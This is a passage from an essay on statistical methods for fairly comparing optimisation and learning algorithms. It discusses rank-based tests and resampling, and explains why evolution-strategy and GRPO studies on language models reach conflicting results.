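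They also argue that the usual summaries hide how unevenly programs perform across games. DIAMOND had the highest mean in their comparison, 1.46, but the lowest score on the 13 games that are hardest for such programs. They propose averaging the easier and harder halves separately and combining the two averages with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either half is low. Scores of 0.1 and 11 have a higher ordinary mean than 0.2 and 10, but about half the harmonic mean. The new measure rewards progress on hard games, but small and possibly random changes near zero also affect it strongly. Their own method, JEDI, trails DIAMOND on the ordinary mean and leads on the new measure, so independent tests of the measure would be useful.

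### One number per problem

Researchers in evolutionary computation usually ask instead whether a method would also win on other problems. García, Molina and colleagues (2009), in *A Study on the Use of Non-Parametric Tests*, analysed a competition in which eleven algorithms each did 25 runs on 25 test functions. They averaged the error over each set of runs, so the sample size for comparing two algorithms is 25, the number of functions. More runs per function would not increase it.

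The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two algorithms by taking the difference between their average errors on each function and ranking these differences by size, ignoring the sign. It then adds up the ranks of the functions that each algorithm won. If neither is better, the two sums should be similar. G-CMA-ES, the best algorithm in the competition, had a sum of 289.5 against 35.5 for BLX-GL50, which gives a p-value of 0.001.

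The Wilcoxon test limits the influence of extreme functions by ranking the differences. On one function, BLX-MA's average error exceeded BLX-GL50's by 47,129, which accounts for 98% of the difference between their overall means. A paired t-test on the 25 differences gives a p-value of 0.318 because that function greatly increases their spread, while the Wilcoxon test gives 0.089. The Wilcoxon test still gives more weight to functions with large errors, since these tend to get the highest ranks.

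The Friedman test compares more than two algorithms by ranking them separately on each problem. With m algorithms, n problems and rank sums R₁ to Rₘ, its statistic is

χ² = 12 / (n × m × (m + 1)) × (R₁² + … + Rₘ²) − 3n(m + 1)

In Barreto and colleagues' example, the three rank sums are 7, 11 and 12, so χ² is 0.2 × 314 − 60 = 2.8, far below the value of about 6 needed for significance. The first algorithm's profile is never below the others, so it is clearly the best on these five problems, but five are too few to support a claim about other problems. García and colleagues compared eleven algorithms and got 41.985, well above the 18.307 needed for significance. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they could distinguish G-CMA-ES from six of the other ten algorithms using all 25 functions, but from only three using the 11 hardest.

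Ranks have their own drawbacks. Barreto and colleagues point out that an algorithm can have the best average rank if it is slightly better on most problems, even if it is terrible on a few. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) notes that the ranking also depends on which other algorithms are included.

Recent studies still work this way, often with medians in the first step. *BOCoDe* (2026), a benchmark for engineering design, takes the median over seeds on each problem and then applies a Friedman test over problems. It includes only problems on which every method returned a valid result, which may hide some failures. *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* tests medians over 29 functions but calculates the size of each difference from the 30 individual runs, which also shows how much the runs of two algorithms overlap.

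### Comparing whole run distributions

A Friedman test gives the better average a better rank even if the difference is negligible. Eftimov and Korošec (2018), in *The Impact of Statistics for Benchmarking in Evolutionary Computation Research*, examine an alternative called Deep Statistical Comparison. On each problem, this method tests whether two algorithms' results over repeated runs have different distributions, and generally gives the algorithms the same rank if it finds no difference. The Friedman test then uses these ranks.

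On one function, GP5-CMAES had a mean error of 3.07 and a median of 1.53, while Sifeg had 1.77 and 1.57. Sifeg had the better mean but not the better median, because a few GP5-CMAES runs were very poor. The distribution test ranked the two as tied. Over all 22 functions, a comparison of these two algorithms and a third gave a p-value of 0.02 with means, 0.04 with medians, and 0.42 or 0.44 with distributions, depending on the test. Eftimov and Korošec chose these three algorithms to show a disagreement, so we can't infer from this example how often the approaches disagree.

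It also doesn't show that the distributions gave the right answer. A tie means only that there were too few runs on that problem to show a difference. If two algorithms were equal, the chance of one doing better on all 22 functions would be one in two million. Yet Deep Statistical Comparison would find no difference even in that case if no single function gave a significant result. With three runs per algorithm, an exact distribution test can never reach the 5% level, so every problem would end in a tie. The approach suits studies with many runs. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark* (2026) used it to compare the results of one unchanged algorithm on differently configured versions of a benchmark.

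### New runs or new tasks?

These approaches differ mainly in what they allow to vary:

| Approach | What it resamples or counts | What the result applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stratified bootstrap | Runs within each task | New runs on the same tasks |
| Wilcoxon or Friedman test on one number per task | Tasks | New tasks of the same kind |
| Deep Statistical Comparison | Tasks, after testing the runs on each | New tasks of the same kind |
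| Bootstrap over tasks and runs | Both | New runs on new tasks of the same kind |

Suppose the true advantage of one method varies between tasks with an SD of 10 points, and the difference between single runs of the two methods on one task also has an SD of 10. With 26 tasks and 5 runs of each method per task, the standard error of the average advantage on those 26 tasks is 10/√130, or 0.9 points. As an estimate of the average advantage on new tasks, it has a standard error of √(10²/26 + 10²/130), or 2.1 points. Increasing the runs per task from 5 to 100 would reduce the standard error for the same tasks to 0.2, but the one for new tasks only to 2.0. Spreading the original 130 runs of each method over 130 different tasks would reduce the standard error for new tasks to 1.2.

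Agarwal and colleagues also found much wider intervals on Atari when they resampled the games as well as the runs. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this kind of variation, using simulated tests of AI agents that operate a computer. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true score for the wider population only 17% of the time when they accounted only for variation between repeated attempts. Coverage rose to 56% when they also accounted for different configurations of the environment, and to 95% when they accounted for different scenarios too.

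The choice of tasks can change which method wins. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods that learn from recorded behaviour on 57 datasets. The winner differed from that on the full set in about 25% of random subsets of 10 datasets, about 15% of subsets of 20, and about 10% of subsets of 25. These rates must fall to zero at 57, where the subset is the full set, so they probably understate the risk that the winner would change on tasks outside the collection. Omi and colleagues also searched through random subsets and found, for each of three methods, a benchmark of 10 or 12 datasets on which that method came clearly first.

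The phrase "of the same kind" in the table matters because nobody draws benchmark tasks at random from all tasks of interest. Omi and colleagues found that rankings agreed poorly between data recorded from humans, scripted controllers and trained programs. Similarly, a significant Wilcoxon test on 25 mathematical functions is only weak evidence of how the methods would compare on factory schedules.

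Comparisons of ES and GRPO seldom include enough tasks for such a test. Hoy and colleagues used four. Even if one method had won on all four, a two-sided Wilcoxon test could not have given a p-value below 0.125 (2/2⁴). A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six tasks, however many times each model is trained.

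## Why do studies of evolution and reinforcement learning disagree?

Repeating the runs of a comparison reduces the influence of chance, but it does nothing about errors that affect every run in the same way. The gap that a study observes between two methods has three parts:

observed gap = true gap + setup error + chance

The gap a study measures between the two methods combines the true gap, a setup error and chance. The true gap is the one that would remain if both methods had equally good settings and were scored on the same test. The setup error is whatever the study's software, settings, prompts and tests add to one method's scores but not to the other's. If single runs have an SD of 5 points, chance gives the difference between the methods' means an SD of 4.1 points with three runs of each method and 0.7 with a hundred, but a setup error of 10 points stays at 10. Two studies with different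 setup errors can therefore reach opposite conclusions, each with a narrow confidence interval.

### Robots and Atari games

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, compared ES with a highly tuned version of TRPO on six control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They ran ES with six seeds, averaged the learning curves, and counted how many simulator steps ES needed to match the performance TRPO reached after five million steps. ES needed fewer steps than TRPO on three of the six tasks. It needed 0.3 times as many on Swimmer and 7.9 times as many on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot.

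That result depends on how well the robot has to walk. ES needed fewer steps than TRPO to make a quarter of TRPO's progress on all six tasks, including Walker2d, where it needed 0.41 times as many. Someone who only needs a robot that shuffles forward would therefore prefer ES on Walker2d, even though someone who needs it to walk well would prefer TRPO, and running more seeds would not resolve that disagreement.

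The same study trained ES on 51 Atari games and compared the scores with published ones for A3C, a reinforcement-learning method. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 58% of the time, so the methods look evenly matched at roughly equal computation. But ES trained on a billion frames of each game and A3C on 320 million, so A3C would probably have come out ahead if both had trained on the same number of frames.

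Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified ES further. Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), trains a program in which each action is a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, with no neural network. They tried a grid of settings on six MuJoCo walking and swimming tasks, using three fixed seeds. For each task they kept the setting with the best average over the three runs, then compared that average with results other groups had published from three to six seeds. They concluded that ARS needed less data overall than nine other methods, including ES, TRPO and PPO.

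ARS takes so little compute that Mania and colleagues could then train it with 100 new seeds per task, using the settings they had already chosen. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. On the original three seeds, ARS had reached the Walker2d target after an average of 24,000 attempts, which suggests that all three runs reached it. If each run had a 20% chance of success, all three would succeed only 0.8% of the time. Tuning makes such a result much more likely, because if 50 settings each had that same 20% chance per run, there would be a 33% chance that at least one setting succeeded in all three runs. The results from the original and new seeds are not strictly comparable, because some of the failed seeds would, according to Mania and colleagues, have reached high scores with more training.

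Running ARS with a hundred seeds showed much more clearly how well it performs. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on Walker2d is about 13% to 29%. The extra seeds did not improve the comparison with other methods, whose scores still came from a few runs in other people's software.

Whether an evolutionary method appears to beat TRPO can depend on whose TRPO scores are used. In the experiments of Salimans and colleagues, TRPO reached an average score of 3,830 on Walker2d after 4.8 million simulator steps. In figures from the developers of SAC, another reinforcement-learning method, TRPO scored about 800 after 5 million. ARS scored 4,205 after 5 million steps, about five times the lower TRPO score, but it needed 8.1 million steps on average to reach 3,830, compared with TRPO's 4.8 million. Both comparisons appear in the same paper. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TRPO scored about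 2,000 after one million steps in one group's figures and about 1,250 after two million in another's.

Researchers also adapted the tasks to suit their own methods. Salimans and colleagues divided each robot's movements into ten discrete steps on the hopping and swimming tasks, because ES explored too little without this. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus for staying upright from the training reward, because ARS had learned to collect it by standing still. They suspect the bonus was meant to help methods that act at random, which cannot stand still so easily. If so, whether the reward includes the bonus affects which kind of method it favours.

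### Opposite results on Countdown

Studies of language models disagree most strikingly on the Countdown task. Qiu and colleagues found that ES beat GRPO on all seven models they trained. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same version of ES, number of training questions and batch size, but found that GRPO did better on both of their models. The table also includes a third model, which Hoy and colleagues trained once with each method. Qiu and colleagues tried two group sizes for GRPO, and the table shows the better result.

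| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qiu and colleagues | 51.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hoy and colleagues | 37.4% | 37.8% |

The two GRPO results on Qwen2.5-1.5B are almost 42 points apart, and repeated runs give conflicting evidence on whether chance could explain the gap. In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, GRPO's accuracy just after Countdown training had an SD of 4.9 points over three runs, which makes a 42-point difference very unlikely to be chance. But the four GRPO runs that Pant and colleagues did on Countdown ranged from 7.7% to 47.0%, so two runs of one setup can differ by nearly this much.

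Chance is still a poor explanation here. Qiu and colleagues tried four settings for GRPO on each model and kept the best. If half of all runs failed at random, all four would fail only 6% of the time. GRPO also reached nearly the same accuracy with both group sizes, 13.9% and 14.8%, and PPO reached 14.2%. It is more likely that something affected all their reinforcement-learning runs on this model.

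For the two small models, the studies' ES accuracies differ by less than 2 points on Llama-3.2-1B but by 16 on Qwen. Abdi and colleagues changed ES in two ways, storing the model's parameters in a different number format and wrapping the questions in Qwen's chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. They report that the template raised accuracy on Countdown with the Qwen model and made almost no difference elsewhere. This matches the pattern in the table, so the prompt format probably accounts for much of the 16 points. It might also account for part of the GRPO difference on Qwen, but not for the 23-point GRPO difference on Llama.

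Tuning is a likely reason for the rest of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues searched a grid of two learning rates, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and two strengths of the KL penalty, 0.001 and 0.005. With only two values of each, the best setting is always at the edge of the grid, and a better one may lie outside it. Each of the four settings was best for at least one of the seven models. The paper takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. It may well be, but settings that differed mostly by luck would produce much the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues call their comparison conservative because they tuned the reinforcement-learning methods for each model but used one fixed setting for ES. That is true only if the search covered good settings for GRPO.

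The studies also used different software. Abdi and colleagues used VERL, a widely used reinforcement-learning library, and updated the model on groups of 32 questions from each batch of 200. Such small choices can change results a lot. However, GRPO does not seem to have been faulty for every model in the earlier study. On Llama-3.2-3B it reached 39.4%, close to Hoy and colleagues' 37.8% and to the 43.2% and 47.0% from Pant and colleagues' two successful runs. If the software was at fault, it mainly affected smaller models.

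The studies also differed in amount of training and in reward, but too little to explain a gap of 42 points. Abdi and colleagues allowed GRPO up to 500 passes through 200 questions, with 30 answers to each. That is up to 3 million answers, as many as ES uses in 500 iterations at the same batch size. The reward for a correct answer was almost the same in both studies.

The choice of checkpoint matters more, though mainly for the smaller gap between the methods. Qiu and colleagues tested ES on 2,000 new questions after 500 iterations. Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation accuracy at any point in training, which tends to overstate performance. This affects both methods, but not necessarily equally, and GRPO's lead on Qwen was only 3.4 points.

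Abdi and colleagues suggest the GRPO implementation, the settings and the evaluation as possible reasons for the disagreement, but they did not test them. The evaluation would be easy to test because they released their trained models. Anyone could run those models on the earlier study's 2,000 questions, using its prompt. If the GRPO model still scored about 56%, the cause would have to be in the training, and the next step would be to run each study's GRPO settings in the other's software. Changing one thing at a time would reveal much more about the cause than repeating either study with ten new seeds.

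### Equal budgets in which unit?

Qiu and colleagues gave ES and GRPO the same number of scored answers. By Hoy and colleagues' count, this means GRPO used about four times as much computation as ES, mainly because it also computes how each parameter affected an answer.

The comparison by Hoy and colleagues favored the other method. The table shows what each method used per task and its accuracy when trained on that task alone.

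| | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scored answers | 40,320 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Computation, relative to GRPO | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Countdown | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The claim that ES matches or exceeds GRPO on every task holds only in the last column, where ES had 11 times as much computation as GRPO and 45 times as many answers. With 3.7 times as much computation, ES was almost 7 points behind GRPO on chemistry. An equal computation budget would have allowed ES only about 27 iterations.

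The ratio of 3.7 also depends on what one counts. GRPO made 20 passes through 200 questions with eight answers each, which is 32,000 answers instead of 40,320. Using the lower number would raise the ratio to 4.7. Counting the generation of each GRPO answer as a separate step would lower the ratio to 3.0. ES used more computation than GRPO by all of these counts.

Extra computation might not have helped GRPO much, because Hoy and colleagues show that both methods' training curves had levelled off. But they also lowered GRPO's learning rate steadily during training, and a curve tends to flatten when the steps become tiny, even if the model could still improve. A longer GRPO run with its own learning-rate schedule would settle this.

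The experiments that trained one model on four tasks in sequence have a further imbalance. With 300 iterations per task, ES lost much of its earlier progress as training went on, so Hoy and colleagues switched to 100 iterations for the rest of the study. They therefore chose the length of ES training partly by how much the model forgot, which is one of the outcomes they were comparing. ES reached its highest accuracies with 300 iterations per task but was stable with 100, so a user cannot get both results from the same setting.

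### One untrained model, two scores

In Hoy and colleagues' study, the same untrained model averaged 61.4% in mathematics in the ES results and 66.2% in the GRPO results. They always had the model choose its most probable token, so repeated tests on the same questions should give nearly the same score. Nothing in their description of the evaluation accounts for the difference.

Different test questions for each GRPO seed would explain only part of the variation. On mathematics, they would produce an SD of about 2.1 points, but the observed SD was 4.0, and three seeds would vary that much from this alone only 3% of the time. On Countdown, with 2,000 questions, the expected SD is 0.8 and the observed SD was 2.1, which would happen about 0.2% of the time. Something else probably differed, such as the number of questions, the prompt or the software that generated the answers.

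Comparing gains instead of final scores can change the conclusion. After all four tasks, GRPO led ES in mathematics by 74.3% to 69.9%, but GRPO had gained 8.1 points from its starting score and ES had gained 8.5 from its own, so the lead disappears. On Countdown, comparing gains increases GRPO's lead from 5.6 points to 9.2.

Subtracting the starting score is right if one arm had easier questions. It could be wrong if the arms used different prompts, because an untrained model may lose points for formatting errors that any training would fix. The difference of 4.8 points could also be partly noise, since GRPO's starting scores varied so much. Researchers can test the untrained model in both arms without doing any training, and if the two scores differ, they should find out why before comparing anything else.

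### Does ES make models forget?

The same studies also disagree about side effects. Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed a model's output less than GRPO did, as measured by KL divergence, and took this as a sign that the model had kept its abilities. Abdi and colleagues found severe forgetting with ES when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage. HellaSwag accuracy fell to about 10% below its best value under ES but stayed stable under GRPO.

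These findings are compatible because whether ES changes a model more or less than GRPO can depend on the prompts used to measure the change. Qiu and colleagues measured KL divergence on prompts similar to those in training. Hoy and colleagues also found less change with ES on such prompts after the Countdown stage, 0.21 nats against 0.38 with GRPO. On the other three tasks, the same ES models had changed more than the GRPO models, by 0.06 against 0.05 nats on mathematics and 0.13 against 0.04 or 0.05 on the other two.

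The length of training matters too. According to the formula that Hoy and colleagues derived, random noise moves the parameters by a distance of

α × √(T × d / N)

where α is the step size, T the number of iterations, d the number of parameters and N the number of perturbed copies per iteration. With their values for one task (α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4.02 billion and N = 30) this gives 86.8, and they measured 87.3. The distance keeps growing after the model has stopped improving. In the experiment of Abdi and colleagues, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. By iteration 500, the parameters would have moved √(500/200), or 1.6, times as far as at iteration 200. A study that stopped ES earlier would have reported less forgetting.

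In that experiment, Abdi and colleagues also used a small KL penalty that discouraged GRPO from moving far from the original model, but they applied no such penalty to ES.

Even without that penalty, Hoy and colleagues got opposite results from two tests of general ability. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, had fallen by 3.7 points with ES and risen by 0.8 points with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it had risen by 2.2 points with ES and fallen by 1.3 points with GRPO. MMLU is the better evidence because it has 14,042 questions, while IFEval has 541, which gives a single score a sampling error of about 1.7 points. On balance, ES probably causes more loss of knowledge in long training, but a group that used only IFEval could have reported the reverse, however many models it trained.

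### A prompt can favour one method

LLM evolutionary search has a similar problem, because someone has to write the prompt that describes the task. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve six times on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Three runs used the system's default prompt, which includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre and trying particular optimisation software. The other three used a minimal prompt that stated little more than the task. All three runs with the default prompt reached the best result that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published, compared with one of the three runs with the minimal prompt.

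Fisher's exact test is a permutation test for successes and failures. Four of the six runs succeeded, and there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose which four. All the runs with the expert prompt succeed in three of these, and all the runs with the minimal prompt succeed in another three. The two-sided p-value is therefore 6/15, or 0.4, so a result at least this lopsided would be quite common if the prompt made no difference. Even three successes with one prompt and none with the other would have given a p-value of 0.1.

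The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the prompt matters. A prompt full of good advice ought to help, so the result is more believable than the p-value alone would make it. With nine runs of each and the same success rates (nine successes against three), the p-value would be 0.009.

Gideoni and colleagues also gave the expert prompt to their two simple methods, and both did worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the variant that shows the model earlier programs fell from 2.636 to 2.621, where higher is better. These are best results from single searches, so chance could explain the differences. But they suspect that someone wrote the expert prompt after watching ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which is a plausible reason why it might help that method and harm others. A warning about a mistake helps a method that often makes it but may only distract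 one that rarely does. If Gideoni and colleagues are right, giving every method the same prompt does not make a comparison fair when the prompt was developed with one of them. They avoided this problem in their main comparison by using minimal prompts for all methods.

How researchers formulate a problem can matter even more. On the uncertainty inequality problem, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and ran into fewer numerical errors. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. If a study had used the old formulation for one method and the new formulation for another, the second method would have looked far better.

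### How to make a comparison fair

A fair budget limits the resource that is scarce for the intended user, which might be computation for a laboratory that trains large models or practice time for someone with a real robot. When the choice isn't obvious, researchers can compare the methods in several units. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 of language-model use per mathematical problem, and also compared the number of programs tested and the hours taken. The simple methods did well by all three measures, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of unit. These methods finished in 1 to 3 hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about 10. For ES and GRPO, plotting accuracy against both scored answers and computation would show where one method overtakes the other.

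Both methods should get the same amount of computation for tuning and the same rule for choosing the best setting. The grid should also extend far enough that the best setting is not at its edge. Hoy and colleagues tried three settings for ES and four for GRPO, which is close to equal. But the best ES setting had the largest noise they tried, so a larger value might have been better, while the best GRPO learning rate had tested values on both sides.

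Trying the same number of settings for each method can still be unfair if one method has more to adjust. ShinkaEvolve has dozens of adjustable settings, while independent sampling has none of its own. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive otherwise, which made the comparison harder on their own methods. Another solution is to use the same settings for every task, as Salimans and colleagues did for ES on Atari. This measures how well a method works without adjustment, whereas tuning for each task measures how well it can work when experts tune it, and comparing an untuned method with a tuned one measures neither.

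The final comparison needs fresh seeds, because the scores used to choose the best settings overstate how well those settings perform. A group with enough compute for 60 training runs could use 30 to try five settings of each of two methods, with three seeds per setting. It could then train the best setting of each method on 15 new seeds and compare only those last 30 runs, which would give 80% power to detect a difference of about one standard deviation. Mania and colleagues did this for their own method, running it on 100 new seeds after tuning it. To complete the comparison, they would have had to tune the rival methods in their own software and run those on new seeds too.
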